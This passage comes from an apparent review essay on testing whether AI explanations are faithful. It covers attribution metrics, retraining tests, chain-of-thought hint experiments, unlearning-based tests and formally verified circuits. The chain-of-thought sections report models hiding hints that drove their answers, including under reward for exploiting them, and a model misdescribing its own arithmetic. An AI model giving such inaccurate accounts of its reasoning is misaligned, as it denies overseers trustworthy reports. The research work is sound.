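The first two rationales both get a perfect sufficiency score, but on comprehensiveness the guarantor alone gets the worst possible score, while the guarantor and income together get the best. If we remove only the guarantor, the applicant still qualifies through income and a clean record. If we remove income as well, the applicant no longer qualifies. Including income improves the score only because income is part of this second reason, since a guarantor is enough whatever the applicant earns.

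*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, a model that outputs "yes" if a network of points has at least one connection. A rationale that names a single connection is therefore sufficient. But if that connection is removed, the others remain and the output stays "yes", so the rationale scores zero for necessity, a measure close to comprehensiveness. A common overall measure of faithfulness combines the two scores in a way that makes the total zero as well. To score above zero, the rationale would have to list every connection. Azzolin and colleagues prove more generally that a rationale has some necessity only if it overlaps with every minimal sufficient reason for the decision.

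Infidelity depends heavily on which changes the tester makes, enough to reverse the ranking of two explanations of the same model. Earlier we had two attributions for the loan approval, the Shapley values (1/6, 1/6 and 2/3) and the three zeros from deleting one feature at a time. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the zeros get a perfect infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values get 0.17. If the tester gives equal weight to all seven ways of removing one or more features, the zeros get 0.43 and the Shapley values get 0.10.

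### A different winner for each measure

The two rationales for the loan tied on one measure, which leaves open whether the measures can actually contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues prove that they can, using a model with four features. Its score for the full input is 20, and these are its scores when only two features remain:

| Features kept | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
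| Model's score | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

They compare three attributions. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two highest-scoring features serve as the rationale. For infidelity, the tester removes one feature at a time.

| Feature scores | Rationale | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 19 | 14 | 0 |
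| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 13 | 15 | 25.5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 14 | 19 | 28 |

Keeping features 2 and 3 gives a score of 7, so the sufficiency of that rationale is 20 − 7 = 13. Removing them leaves features 1 and 4, which give a score of 5, so its comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15. The rationale with features 3 and 4 is slightly worse on sufficiency, at 14, but clearly better on comprehensiveness, at 19.

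Each measure ranks a different attribution first, and the one with a perfect infidelity score ranks last on the other two. The measures disagree because features 3 and 4 can largely substitute for each other. Removing feature 3 lowers the score by 2 and removing feature 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. Testers who remove features one at a time miss this larger drop. The model is not especially unusual, since removing a feature never raises its score.

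### Three choices behind every test

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such tests differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the results into one number. They describe eight published measures in these terms.

Comprehensiveness measures a single fall in the model's score after features are removed. AOPC also measures falls in the score, but it removes features step by step, starting with the highest-ranked, and averages the falls. Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of features and calculates the correlation between the falls and the groups' total attribution scores. How a test judges the model's responses matters because doubling every attribution score leaves a correlation unchanged but can greatly increase infidelity.

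How a test judges responses can matter just as much. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features. In one set-up, the scores correlated at 0.26 with the features' importance, but at about −0.05 with the direction of their effects. A tester could therefore find SHAP moderately faithful or not faithful at all, depending on which of these they measured.

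According to Shanklin and colleagues, the word "faithful" cannot settle the three choices because rationales and attribution scores make no definite claim. Sufficiency tests the claim that the features an explanation selects are enough for the prediction, while comprehensiveness tests the claim that the model needed them. The choice between the two tests therefore depends on what the explanation is for, such as telling loan applicants why a lender refused them.

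Another view is that the tests all measure the same quantity and disagree because each has some error. If so, better engineering should bring them into agreement. There is some evidence of such error. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular measures correlate only weakly, and that some depend strongly on settings whose influence their designers did not document. They recommend using several different measures and reporting where they disagree.

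But error can't explain the disagreement in the four-feature example, where every number is exact and the three measures still produce three different winners. At least some disagreement therefore comes from how the measures are defined, and averaging them would only mix measurements of different things. Shanklin and colleagues accept that other differences, such as in the value that replaces a removed feature, could be due to error in some settings.

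They argue that all eight measures share one understanding of faithfulness, which is accuracy about the model's behaviour. However, their framework allows only tests that judge explanations by the model's outputs, so this agreement partly results from that restriction. Someone who follows Jacovi and Goldberg in wanting an accurate description of the model's reasoning process could object that all eight measure something other than faithfulness.

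### Inputs unlike anything in training

Most of these tests share a source of error. If a tester deletes half the words of a film review, the model receives a text unlike anything it was trained on. Its output may change because the text is strange, rather than because the missing words mattered. The loan rule does not have this problem, because an input with some features set to 0 still describes a possible applicant.

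In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) replaced every word of the input with a marker for a hidden word. Models with ordinary training then did worse than they would have by always picking the most common class, which is a sensible guess when the only information left is the length of the text.

**Retraining.** Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tester ranks the features of every input by their importance scores, removes the highest-ranked ones from the whole dataset, and trains a new model on what is left. Because the new model was trained on inputs with these gaps, a drop in accuracy probably means that the removed features contained useful information. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method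 and each amount of removal. In a check on artificial data, they removed the useful features last, and accuracy stayed level until the removal reached those features at 75%.

The drawback is that ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the one that needed explaining. Suppose a lender's model relies on income, and the data also include savings, which rise and fall with income. A new model trained without income could use savings and be just as accurate. ROAR would then suggest that income was unimportant, because the data allow accurate predictions without it, even though the lender's model relies on it. Hooker and colleagues note that when several features are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

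The new model can also learn the class from the position of the gaps if an attribution method tends to highlight the top of the image for one class and the bottom for another. The position is then the same kind of signal as in Jacovi and Goldberg's Trojan explanations. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits this discovery to the developers of ROAD, a later test that fills in the gaps instead of retraining the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD are also biased towards blurry attributions.

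**Training with hidden words.** Madsen, Reddy and Chandar instead prepare the model for the test during the final stage of training. They leave half of the examples in each batch intact and hide a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, in the other half. They tried this on 16 datasets with RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, and it did not reduce accuracy on normal inputs. With a few exceptions, a statistical check also found no sign that the model's internal numbers were unusual when words were hidden.

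They could then test attribution methods on the model itself. They hid the 10% of words with the highest scores, recalculated the scores, hid another 10%, and so on. The figures below show how much faster accuracy fell than when they hid words at random, measured as the area between the two curves. A negative figure means the method did worse than random.

| Attribution method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Synthetic stories (bAbI-2) |
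|---|---|---|
| Leaving out one word at a time | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Size of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 19.7 |

Gradient times input did worse than random on the film reviews but clearly better on the stories, so a method that succeeds on one task may fail on another.

This remedy has a big advantage over ROAR because it can test the model that people use. Madsen and colleagues describe the general idea as replacing inherently explainable models with "inherently measurable" ones. But the remedy doesn't help with an existing model unless its owner is willing to change it by training it further. A model trained on fragments may also rely on its input differently from one trained only on whole texts. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar believe that their training makes some explanations more faithful, but they couldn't compare the explanations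 with those of an ordinary model because the test isn't valid for ordinary models.

### Testing the tests

In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) made an early attempt to find out which of the disagreeing measures can identify a faithful explanation. They had noticed that LIME's explanation of a film review ranked best of four on one measure and worst on sufficiency.

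The study had no known correct explanations to compare against, so it paired each explanation from a real method with a set of random scores, on the assumption that the real one was very likely more faithful. It then counted how often each measure rated the real explanation higher. For BERT, one of the two types of model tested, comprehensiveness did so in 77% of pairs on average and sufficiency in 74%. A test based only on whether deleting the top word changes the decision did so in 8%. That figure is low because deleting one word seldom changes a decision, so most pairs were ties, and ties counted as failures.

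Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which were also quick to calculate. But telling a real method from random numbers is an easy test, and their experiment could not show whether a measure gives the better of two serious explanations a higher score.

### Planted reasons

To test that, researchers need models whose reasons they know, so they plant the reasons themselves. Bastings and colleagues added misleading shortcuts to real datasets and checked whether attribution methods could find them. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) used formal languages, which are artificial languages with exactly known rules, to evaluate methods that detect interactions between features. *Pando*'s planted decision trees serve the same purpose.

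Zaman and Srivastava also tested CC-SHAP and other measures on models in which they had planted reasons. In their counting task, a model is asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. If the model classifies a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture, the answer is still two, but a good measure should rate the explanation that counts the countertop as more faithful than the one that counts the grape.

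The table shows how often each measure did this for two of the four tasks, when the explanation was a chain of thought given before the answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the tester does | Fact checking, Qwen | Fact checking, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the reasoning short | 75% | 42% | 47% | 29% |
| Replaces the reasoning with dots | 82% | 28% | 43% | 27% |
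| Adds mistakes to the reasoning | 49% | 41% | 58% | 42% |
| Rewords the reasoning | 56% | 56% | 61% | 58% |
| Compares word contributions (CC-SHAP) | 56% | 60% | 54% | 51% |

No measure was significantly better than guessing on all four tasks with both models. Rewording came closest, with results significantly better than guessing in five of eight cases. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave the best result in the table for one model and almost the worst for the other. On the hardest task, which required several steps of reasoning, no measure was significantly better than guessing. Using larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, did not clearly improve the results.

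Zaman and Srivastava suspect that part of the problem is again strange inputs, since reasoning that stops mid-sentence may confuse the model whether or not the reasoning is faithful. This would fit the better results for rewording, which keeps the text normal. Another part of the problem is easier to solve, by measuring changes in the model's confidence, as in the table. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, as the original tests do, the 82% for dots fell to 1%, because the answer nearly always changed for both explanations or for neither.

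The edits did not always succeed in planting the intended reasons. For fact checking, the edited models nearly always assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one, so the poor results on that task are probably due to flaws in the measures. For analogies between capital cities, they did so in fewer than half of the cases, so the results on that task are weak evidence about any measure.

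A method or measure that does well on a model with a planted reason may not do well on an ordinary model. A planted reason is usually simple and strong, such as one word that decides the class, while an ordinary decision may combine many weak influences. Bastings and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar infer that results from models with planted reasons don't carry over to other models. Failure is more informative than success, because nobody should trust an attribution method in general if it can't find a single decisive word, though it might still work on some particular model.

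### What a high score establishes

On the loan rule, the rationale {guarantor, income} gets perfect scores for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. This means the lender would approve the applicant on these features alone and refuse the applicant without them.

Perfect scores don't establish that the model used the features a rationale names, and a low score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. The version of the loan program that never reads this applicant's guarantor makes the same eight decisions, so every rationale gets the same scores. The rationale {income, no default} is exactly right for that program, yet its comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible. The rationale with perfect scores names the unread guarantor and leaves out the clean record.

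An explanation can also score well by claiming very little. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) derives predictions from each explanation and checks them against the model's behaviour in new situations. The paper acknowledges that this score measures whether the claims are correct, not how much of the behaviour they cover, and that an explanation with a few simple claims may face an easier test, so it separately reports how informative each explanation is.

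High scores are even weaker evidence when a method searches for them directly. The best score on Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's film review data, 56.4, came from a method that tries many orders of hiding words and keeps those that damage the model's predictions most. This is a good way to find words the model needs, but the score is no longer an independent check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* studies whether training a model to improve on one measure of faithfulness also improves it on others. It concludes that current measures capture different notions of faithfulness, and that researchers should work out what each one measures and where it fails instead of looking for a universal score.

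## Written reasoning that leaves things out

A chain of thought can fail as an explanation by giving a reason the model did not act on, or by omitting one it did. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies misleading outputs of language models, adds a subtler failure, in which the arguments sound valid but emphasize what supports the answer and play down the rest. Omissions are especially hard to find by reading, because the reader has to know what is missing. Researchers address this by supplying the reason themselves, so they know what to look for.

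### The hint experiment

The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a sentence saying that a professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought written in step 2 mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains never mentioned the pattern and gave reasons for whichever answer fit it.

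In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to questions for two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used hints more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

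*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open models, 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The next table covers the five text-based hints. The first percentage comes from an AI judge that checked whether the chain relied on the hint to reach its answer. The second comes from a search for telltale words, followed by a panel of three AI judges if the search found nothing.

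| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
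| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ by 43 percentage points for the professor hint. A chain that contains "the professor believes C, but let me work it out" and then arrives at C passes the word search, but a judge could reasonably fail it. Chance may also help explain the low figure for the earlier-conversation hint. That hint changed only about 11% of answers, so a larger share of the switches could have happened by chance, and in those cases a chain that did not mention the hint omitted nothing.

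By the judge's count, the models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size explained very little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% Anthropic had measured. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge counted more statements as acknowledgements, and that the model may have changed. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, had measured 59% for R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. With results of 39%, 59% and 75% for nominally the same model, no single percentage can describe how complete its reasoning is.

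How much is left out also depends on which text people read. Young's word search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but in only 28.6% of the final answers that users see. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) used a probe of Qwen3-8B's internal states to decide when a hint had driven the answer. In those cases, the full output acknowledged the hint over 90% of the time, and the final answer did so at most 41% of the time. The chain also discussed the hint in many cases where the probe found no reliance on it, so this model's chains mentioned the hint too often.

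Other 2026 experiments make the hint harder to use or to notice. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), the model has to work the hint out, for example by multiplying large numbers. The 11 models tended to write this working down even when they could have managed without it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, studied hints about a user's opinions. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the hint might be a summary of the user's politics or a collection of their emails. Gema and colleagues required the chain to state the decision to tailor the answer, because a chain can mention the user's politics once and then argue that side throughout without saying why. All 15 models stated this decision less often when they had to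 infer the opinion from raw documents, and also when the same text arrived through a tool instead of in the user's message. The second gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Results from hints placed in the question may therefore overstate how often models disclose a hint's influence when they read emails and files.

### Whether silence is only incompleteness

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025), Zaman and Srivastava argued that a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They first confirmed the usual result on three small models, whose chains omitted the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then examined the chains that omitted it in three other ways.

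If replacing a model's chain of thought with three dots changes its answer, the chain affected the answer. With the professor hint on a set of school science questions, the replacement changed Gemma 3 4B's answer for 531 of 1,181 silent chains. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it changed the answer for none of 83.

To give the models more chances to mention the hint, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 chains of thought for each question and estimated how often at least one chain in a group of a given size would mention it. They didn't force longer chains, since a model may stop early or write unnaturally if it has to continue. Length doesn't seem to be the problem anyway, as Chen and colleagues found that chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. With 16 chains, the estimate for Gemma and the professor hint was close to 90%. For the other two small models it stayed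 below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that chains that don't mention the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the chance of at least one mention can never fall as the number of attempts grows, whatever the reason some chains omit the hint. On the science questions, 17% of Gemma's single chains mentioned the professor. If every new chain had an independent 17% chance, at least one of 16 chains would mention the professor 95% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava also argue that random mentions would produce similar growth for all hints. But only 10 of Gemma's 2,282 chains mentioned the metadata, and at that rate 16 attempts would produce a mention only about 7% of the time, so the growth would look almost flat. The experiment shows that Gemma can mention the professor,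 but it doesn't show why a particular chain didn't.

**Separating two paths.** A hint can affect the answer directly, or it can change the written reasoning, which then changes the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls the direct path a shortcut and regards only reasoning that passes through the text as faithful. To separate the two effects, Zaman and Srivastava combine questions and chains from different runs and measure the probability of the hinted answer. Here is an example with invented numbers:

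| Question | Chain of thought | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 50% |

The direct effect is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points, and the indirect effect, through the text, is 50 − 10 = 40. In the real experiment with the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains did not mention the professor. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect for the metadata hint, which states the answer outright, and usually smaller for the black squares hint. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the chains written with the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

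This is the best evidence in the paper, because it shows that chains of thought that don't mention the hint can still influence the answer. It doesn't show that these chains fully report where the answer came from. A hint could lead the model to write a slanted argument, which could then lead it to the answer. Such a chain would accurately show the last stage of the process but leave out the hint that started it.

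The decision may also begin before the model starts writing. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) found that probes of a model's internal states before it had written anything predicted its use of a hint as accurately as an AI monitor did after reading the whole chain of thought.

### Why a missing cause can mislead

Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be useful without matching the computation step by step. They object to chains that omit a cause the answer depended on, because professionals may rely on the text to check the model. In their example, a self-driving car detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. Its written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead", so engineers who trust the text will look for the fault in the wrong place.

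When Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) revised the paper, they had a language model classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought. About 22% had methods or safety claims that depended on the chains being faithful, including 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. In response to Zaman and Srivastava, they grant that hint experiments can overstate unfaithfulness but say that any notable amount is still dangerous.

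The revised paper distinguishes chains that are "actively misleading" from those that are "lossy, not false". It puts silent hints in the first group, because the chain presents a false account of how the model decided. It puts hidden shortcuts, such as the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, in the second group. Researchers who traced the computation found that the model partly used a kind of lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. This seems a poor example of an explanation that is only incomplete, because the description was false if the model never carried a digit.

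Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of a chain of thought false, but a chain that omits one is still not completely faithful.

### Which omissions count

A chain of thought a few hundred words long has to omit nearly all of a computation that involves billions of weights. Both sides agree on this, so they need a standard for which omissions matter. The standard could require the text to mention every influence on the answer, to mention every influence that would change the answer, or to let a reader predict what the model will do.

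In one of Zaman and Srivastava's transcripts, a model is asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs to operate, with the options magical, closed, broken and open. Without a hint, it writes that the path must be complete, or "closed", and chooses that. When given metadata that list "open" as the answer, it writes that a computer needs power, that the power comes through an electrical path, and that the path must be unobstructed for electricity to flow. It concludes that the path must be open, and never mentions the metadata.

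If a faithful chain must mention every influence on the answer, the chain written with the hint fails, but so does the correct one written without it. Neither mentions the order of the options, the exact wording of the question or the training examples from which the model learned about circuits. No readable text could list every influence, so good and bad chains alike fail this standard. Chains also aren't usually presented as complete lists of influences.

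One standard requires written reasoning to mention every influence that would change the answer. The hinted chain fails this standard because it omits the metadata, without which the model answers "closed". One more sentence would correct the omission: "The metadata give 'open' as the answer, so I take 'unobstructed' to mean 'open'." The unhinted chain can leave out the order of the options if reordering them does not change the answer.

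This standard has two problems. Countless changes to the question could change the answer, such as replacing "computer" with "garden gate", so testers have to say which changes they mean. They also have to consider combinations of changes, because the loan applicant in the top row would still have been approved after any single change.

**Letting a reader predict.** A reader of the hinted chain would wrongly expect the model to answer "open" when it gets the question without metadata. If the reader only had to predict the answer to the same prompt, the chain would pass, since it states the answer. Whether a chain passes therefore depends on which inputs the reader is tested on. Zaman and Srivastava note that a chain can let readers reproduce a prediction without mentioning the hint. Conversely, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found chains that gave no incorrect cause but would not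 have let anyone predict what the model did.

The second standard fits completeness best, provided that testers specify the changes in advance. It requires the reasons behind the answer rather than the arithmetic, and a chain appears to give only the reasons. The third is more practical to measure, but a false account that happens to predict well can still meet it.

Some researchers doubt that a chain of thought gives reasons at all. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports the view of Levy and colleagues that it may be best to regard the text as an "externalized computational state", rather like a person's scratch paper. If so, leaving things out isn't a flaw in the text, but nobody should present it to a doctor or a judge as the model's explanation.

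### Erasing a step from the model

The hint experiment changes the question, while other tests edit the chain of thought. But if a tester deletes a step from the text, the model's weights may still contain the information in that step, which lets the model fill the gap. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore try to remove the information from the weights (*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, 2025).

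Tutek and colleagues split a model's written chain of reasoning into sentences. For one sentence at a time, they briefly train the model to make that sentence less likely, which should weaken the knowledge it contains. The model then answers the question again without writing any reasoning. If erasing any one sentence changes the answer, they count the chain as faithful. To check that the training hasn't damaged the model more broadly, they ask it 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, about 95% to 99% of those answers stayed the same, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

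Across four models and four sets of questions, between 22% and 71% of chains counted as faithful. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, this was more than the share of chains in which an added mistake changed the answer. Tutek and colleagues consider their figures a lower limit, because the training may fail to erase the information, and erasing a real reason may not change the answer if the model has another one.

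They found that the more thoroughly they erased sentences, the more often answers changed, and took this as a sign that the chains were generally faithful. But stronger training also does more damage. Zaman and Srivastava tried different strengths on Gemma 3 4B with the school science questions and no hints:

| Learning rate (strength of the training) | Chains counted as faithful | Answers to other questions unchanged |
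|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 3.3% | 100% |
| 0.000003 | 10.0% | 98.7% |
| 0.000005 | 26.7% | 96.5% |
| 0.00001 | 80.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.00003 | 96.7% | 65.3% |

The reported result uses the strongest setting that left at least 95% of the other answers unchanged. This limit is sensible, because a changed answer is more informative when the other answers stay the same, but it is also arbitrary. The result for the same model can be anything from 3% to 97% depending on the setting, so the percentage means little unless the setting is given with it.

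Erasing sentences cannot test for anything the chain leaves out. Zaman and Srivastava applied the method to chains that did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a sentence that changed the answer again when erased. These chains probably included something the model used, even though they omitted the hint.

People are also poor at telling which reasoning steps mattered. Tutek and colleagues asked participants how strongly each step supported the model's answer, and compared the ratings with how much erasing that step lowered the answer's probability. The correlation was 0.15, and it rose to 0.27 when the researchers excluded steps whose removal had made the answer more likely.

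## What has been proved faithful so far

Some explanations, unlike chains of thought, have been proved faithful, though each proof covers a narrow claim, a small model or both. These proofs count against the claim that an explanation can never be completely faithful.

### Models that people can read

The easiest models to explain faithfully are those made of readable rules. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) studies rule sets for credit decisions. Such a model refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule, such as "income below $5,000". The lender can explain a refusal by giving the applicant the exact rule the model used.

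Lenders may not want to disclose their exact rules, because a competitor who collected enough of them could copy the model. Zhong, Chen and Rudin therefore add other conditions that the applicant meets, such as "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". The longer explanation reveals less about the model because it describes fewer people, but the model still refuses everyone it describes. They call an explanation completely faithful if it contains all the conditions of a rule that the applicant met.

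They then used the explanations to predict the model's decisions on new applicants in three credit datasets. The explanations never predicted a refusal for someone the model accepted, so their false positive rate was 0 on all three. LIME's rates were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%. The zeros follow from the definition, because anyone who meets the longer list of conditions also meets the rule.

The guarantee covers only the claim that these conditions were enough for refusal. The loan applicant in the bottom row of the earlier table has no steady income, no guarantor and a past default. The first two are enough for refusal. If the lender also cites the default, the explanation still counts as completely faithful, but the applicant may wrongly conclude that a clean record would have helped.

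Zhong, Chen and Rudin reply that the lender could split "income below $5,000" into one rule for people aged 20 or under and another for older people, which would make the longer explanation a rule of the model. But that would be a different model with the same outputs. The one in use checks whether income is below $5,000 and never checks age. They add that the most common kind of model in financial risk scoring can be converted into a rule set, so exact explanations are available for much real lending, though none of these models is a neural network.

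### Sufficient reasons that a verifier has checked

Researchers can similarly prove that certain pixels are enough to determine how a neural network classifies an image, meaning that if those pixels keep their values, no small change to the others can alter the answer. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample. It checks whole ranges of pixel values at once, so it can sometimes rule out every counterexample among infinitely many images.

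*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the standard way to find a minimal set. We start with all the pixels, which are trivially sufficient, and let one vary. If the verifier confirms that the rest are still sufficient, we remove that pixel from the explanation. We then repeat the test with the next pixel.

Checking every pixel separately and dropping all those that pass would be quicker but unsound, as *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out. Two pixels can each be irrelevant alone but matter together, like income and the guarantor for the loan applicant in the top row.

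FAME instead calculates an upper limit on how far each pixel could push the output towards a different answer. If the limits for a group of pixels add up to too little to change the answer, the whole group can go. The method errs on the safe side, so the remaining pixels are certainly enough, but some may be unnecessary. Boumazouza and colleagues compared it with VeriX+, which uses an exact verifier, on an ordinary Apple computer:

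| Task and type of network | VeriX+: pixels kept | VeriX+: time | FAME: pixels kept | FAME: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 225 | 9 s |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 122 | 6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 5 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 7 s |

FAME often kept fewer pixels than the exact method, VeriX+, because an image can have many minimal sets of different sizes and VeriX+ finds only one of them. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced explanations for a small residual network that classifies photographs, and they say exact methods become intractable for that network.

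A digit image has 784 pixels, so these explanations keep between 16% and 36% of it, which is a lot for a person to interpret. The proofs also cover only tiny changes. In the digit experiments, each pixel could change by at most 0.05, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. So the 225 pixels might not be enough if somebody erased the others, whereas a guarantor is enough for the loan whatever the other conditions are.

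The averages exclude images that keep the same classification under every change of that size. For those images, the empty set of pixels is a proven sufficient reason. The guarantee is perfect, but the explanation gives no information about which pixels mattered.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Checking a sufficient reason is easy for a decision tree. We follow every branch compatible with the fixed features and see whether they all end in the same decision. Boumazouza and colleagues note that the problem is tractable for several kinds of model but computationally hard for neural networks.

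Checking whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason for a network's decision can be as hard as the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem. A network can compute any logical formula, because a few simple neurons are enough for each logical operation. Suppose a network approves an application only if a long formula is true, and it has refused one. The empty set is a sufficient reason for the refusal exactly when no combination of inputs makes the formula true, and finding out whether any does is the satisfiability problem. A method that solved it quickly for every formula would also solve many other difficult search problems quickly. Trying every combination is feasible for 30 yes-or-no inputs but not for 300, which have about 10^90 combinations.

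*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* cites the same general result that exact verification is NP-hard for networks made of the most common type of neuron. Finding the smallest sufficient reason, rather than a minimal one, also requires searching over sets of features.

These results concern the worst case, and the times in the table suggest that trained networks may be easier. They also concern how hard it is to find or check an explanation, not whether one exists. But they imply that confirming an explanation is harder than refuting it, which takes only one counterexample.

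### Circuits with a guarantee

Verifiers can also check claims about the inside of a network. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan combine a network and a proposed circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input. They fix everything outside the circuit at zero. The verifier determines whether any input close to the given images could make the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. The researchers start from the full network and remove one component at a time for as long as the outputs provably stay within that tolerance.

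| Task | Components in the network | Average certified circuit | Average time | Uncertified circuits that pass the same check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 6.8 | 3 min | 9.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 15.8 | 10 min | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 29.6 | 17 min | 27.6% |
| Photographs of objects | 72 filters | 19.2 | 50 min | 46.5% |

A filter is a unit that detects the same small pattern anywhere in an image. The last column covers circuits found by the usual kind of search, which compares the circuit with the network only on the images themselves. That search took less than a second and found circuits of similar size, but most of them failed to match the network on some inputs very close to those images. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of these circuits on which the verifier timed out.

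The guarantee is narrow. Each certified circuit covers only three images of one class (or three ordinary inputs, for the aircraft) and their close neighbours, and the digit network has only 10,479 parameters. A circuit is also just a list of parts, so a reader who knows which 16 neurons are enough still doesn't know what they compute.

Fixing the other components at zero is also an arbitrary choice. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer a second guarantee, that the circuit matches the network for any values the other components could take on inputs in the region. For the photographs, this took 90 minutes per circuit, and the circuits kept an average of 66 of the network's 72 filters.

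A circuit may not be the smallest possible even if removing any single part changes its result. One toy example combines x₂ and two copies of x₁ with XOR. The copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Removing any one of the three parts changes the result, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. A search that only tries removing one part at a time would stop at three parts when one is enough.

**Stability on larger models.** *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) works with much larger models, including the language model GPT-2 Small, but certifies a circuit's stability instead. The circuit that a search finds can change if researchers replace a few of the examples they give the search. The paper's method guarantees that the circuit stays the same if somebody adds, removes or replaces up to r examples.

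They delete examples at random, run the search on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component is certified if the search includes it in nearly every run. The number of changes covered is

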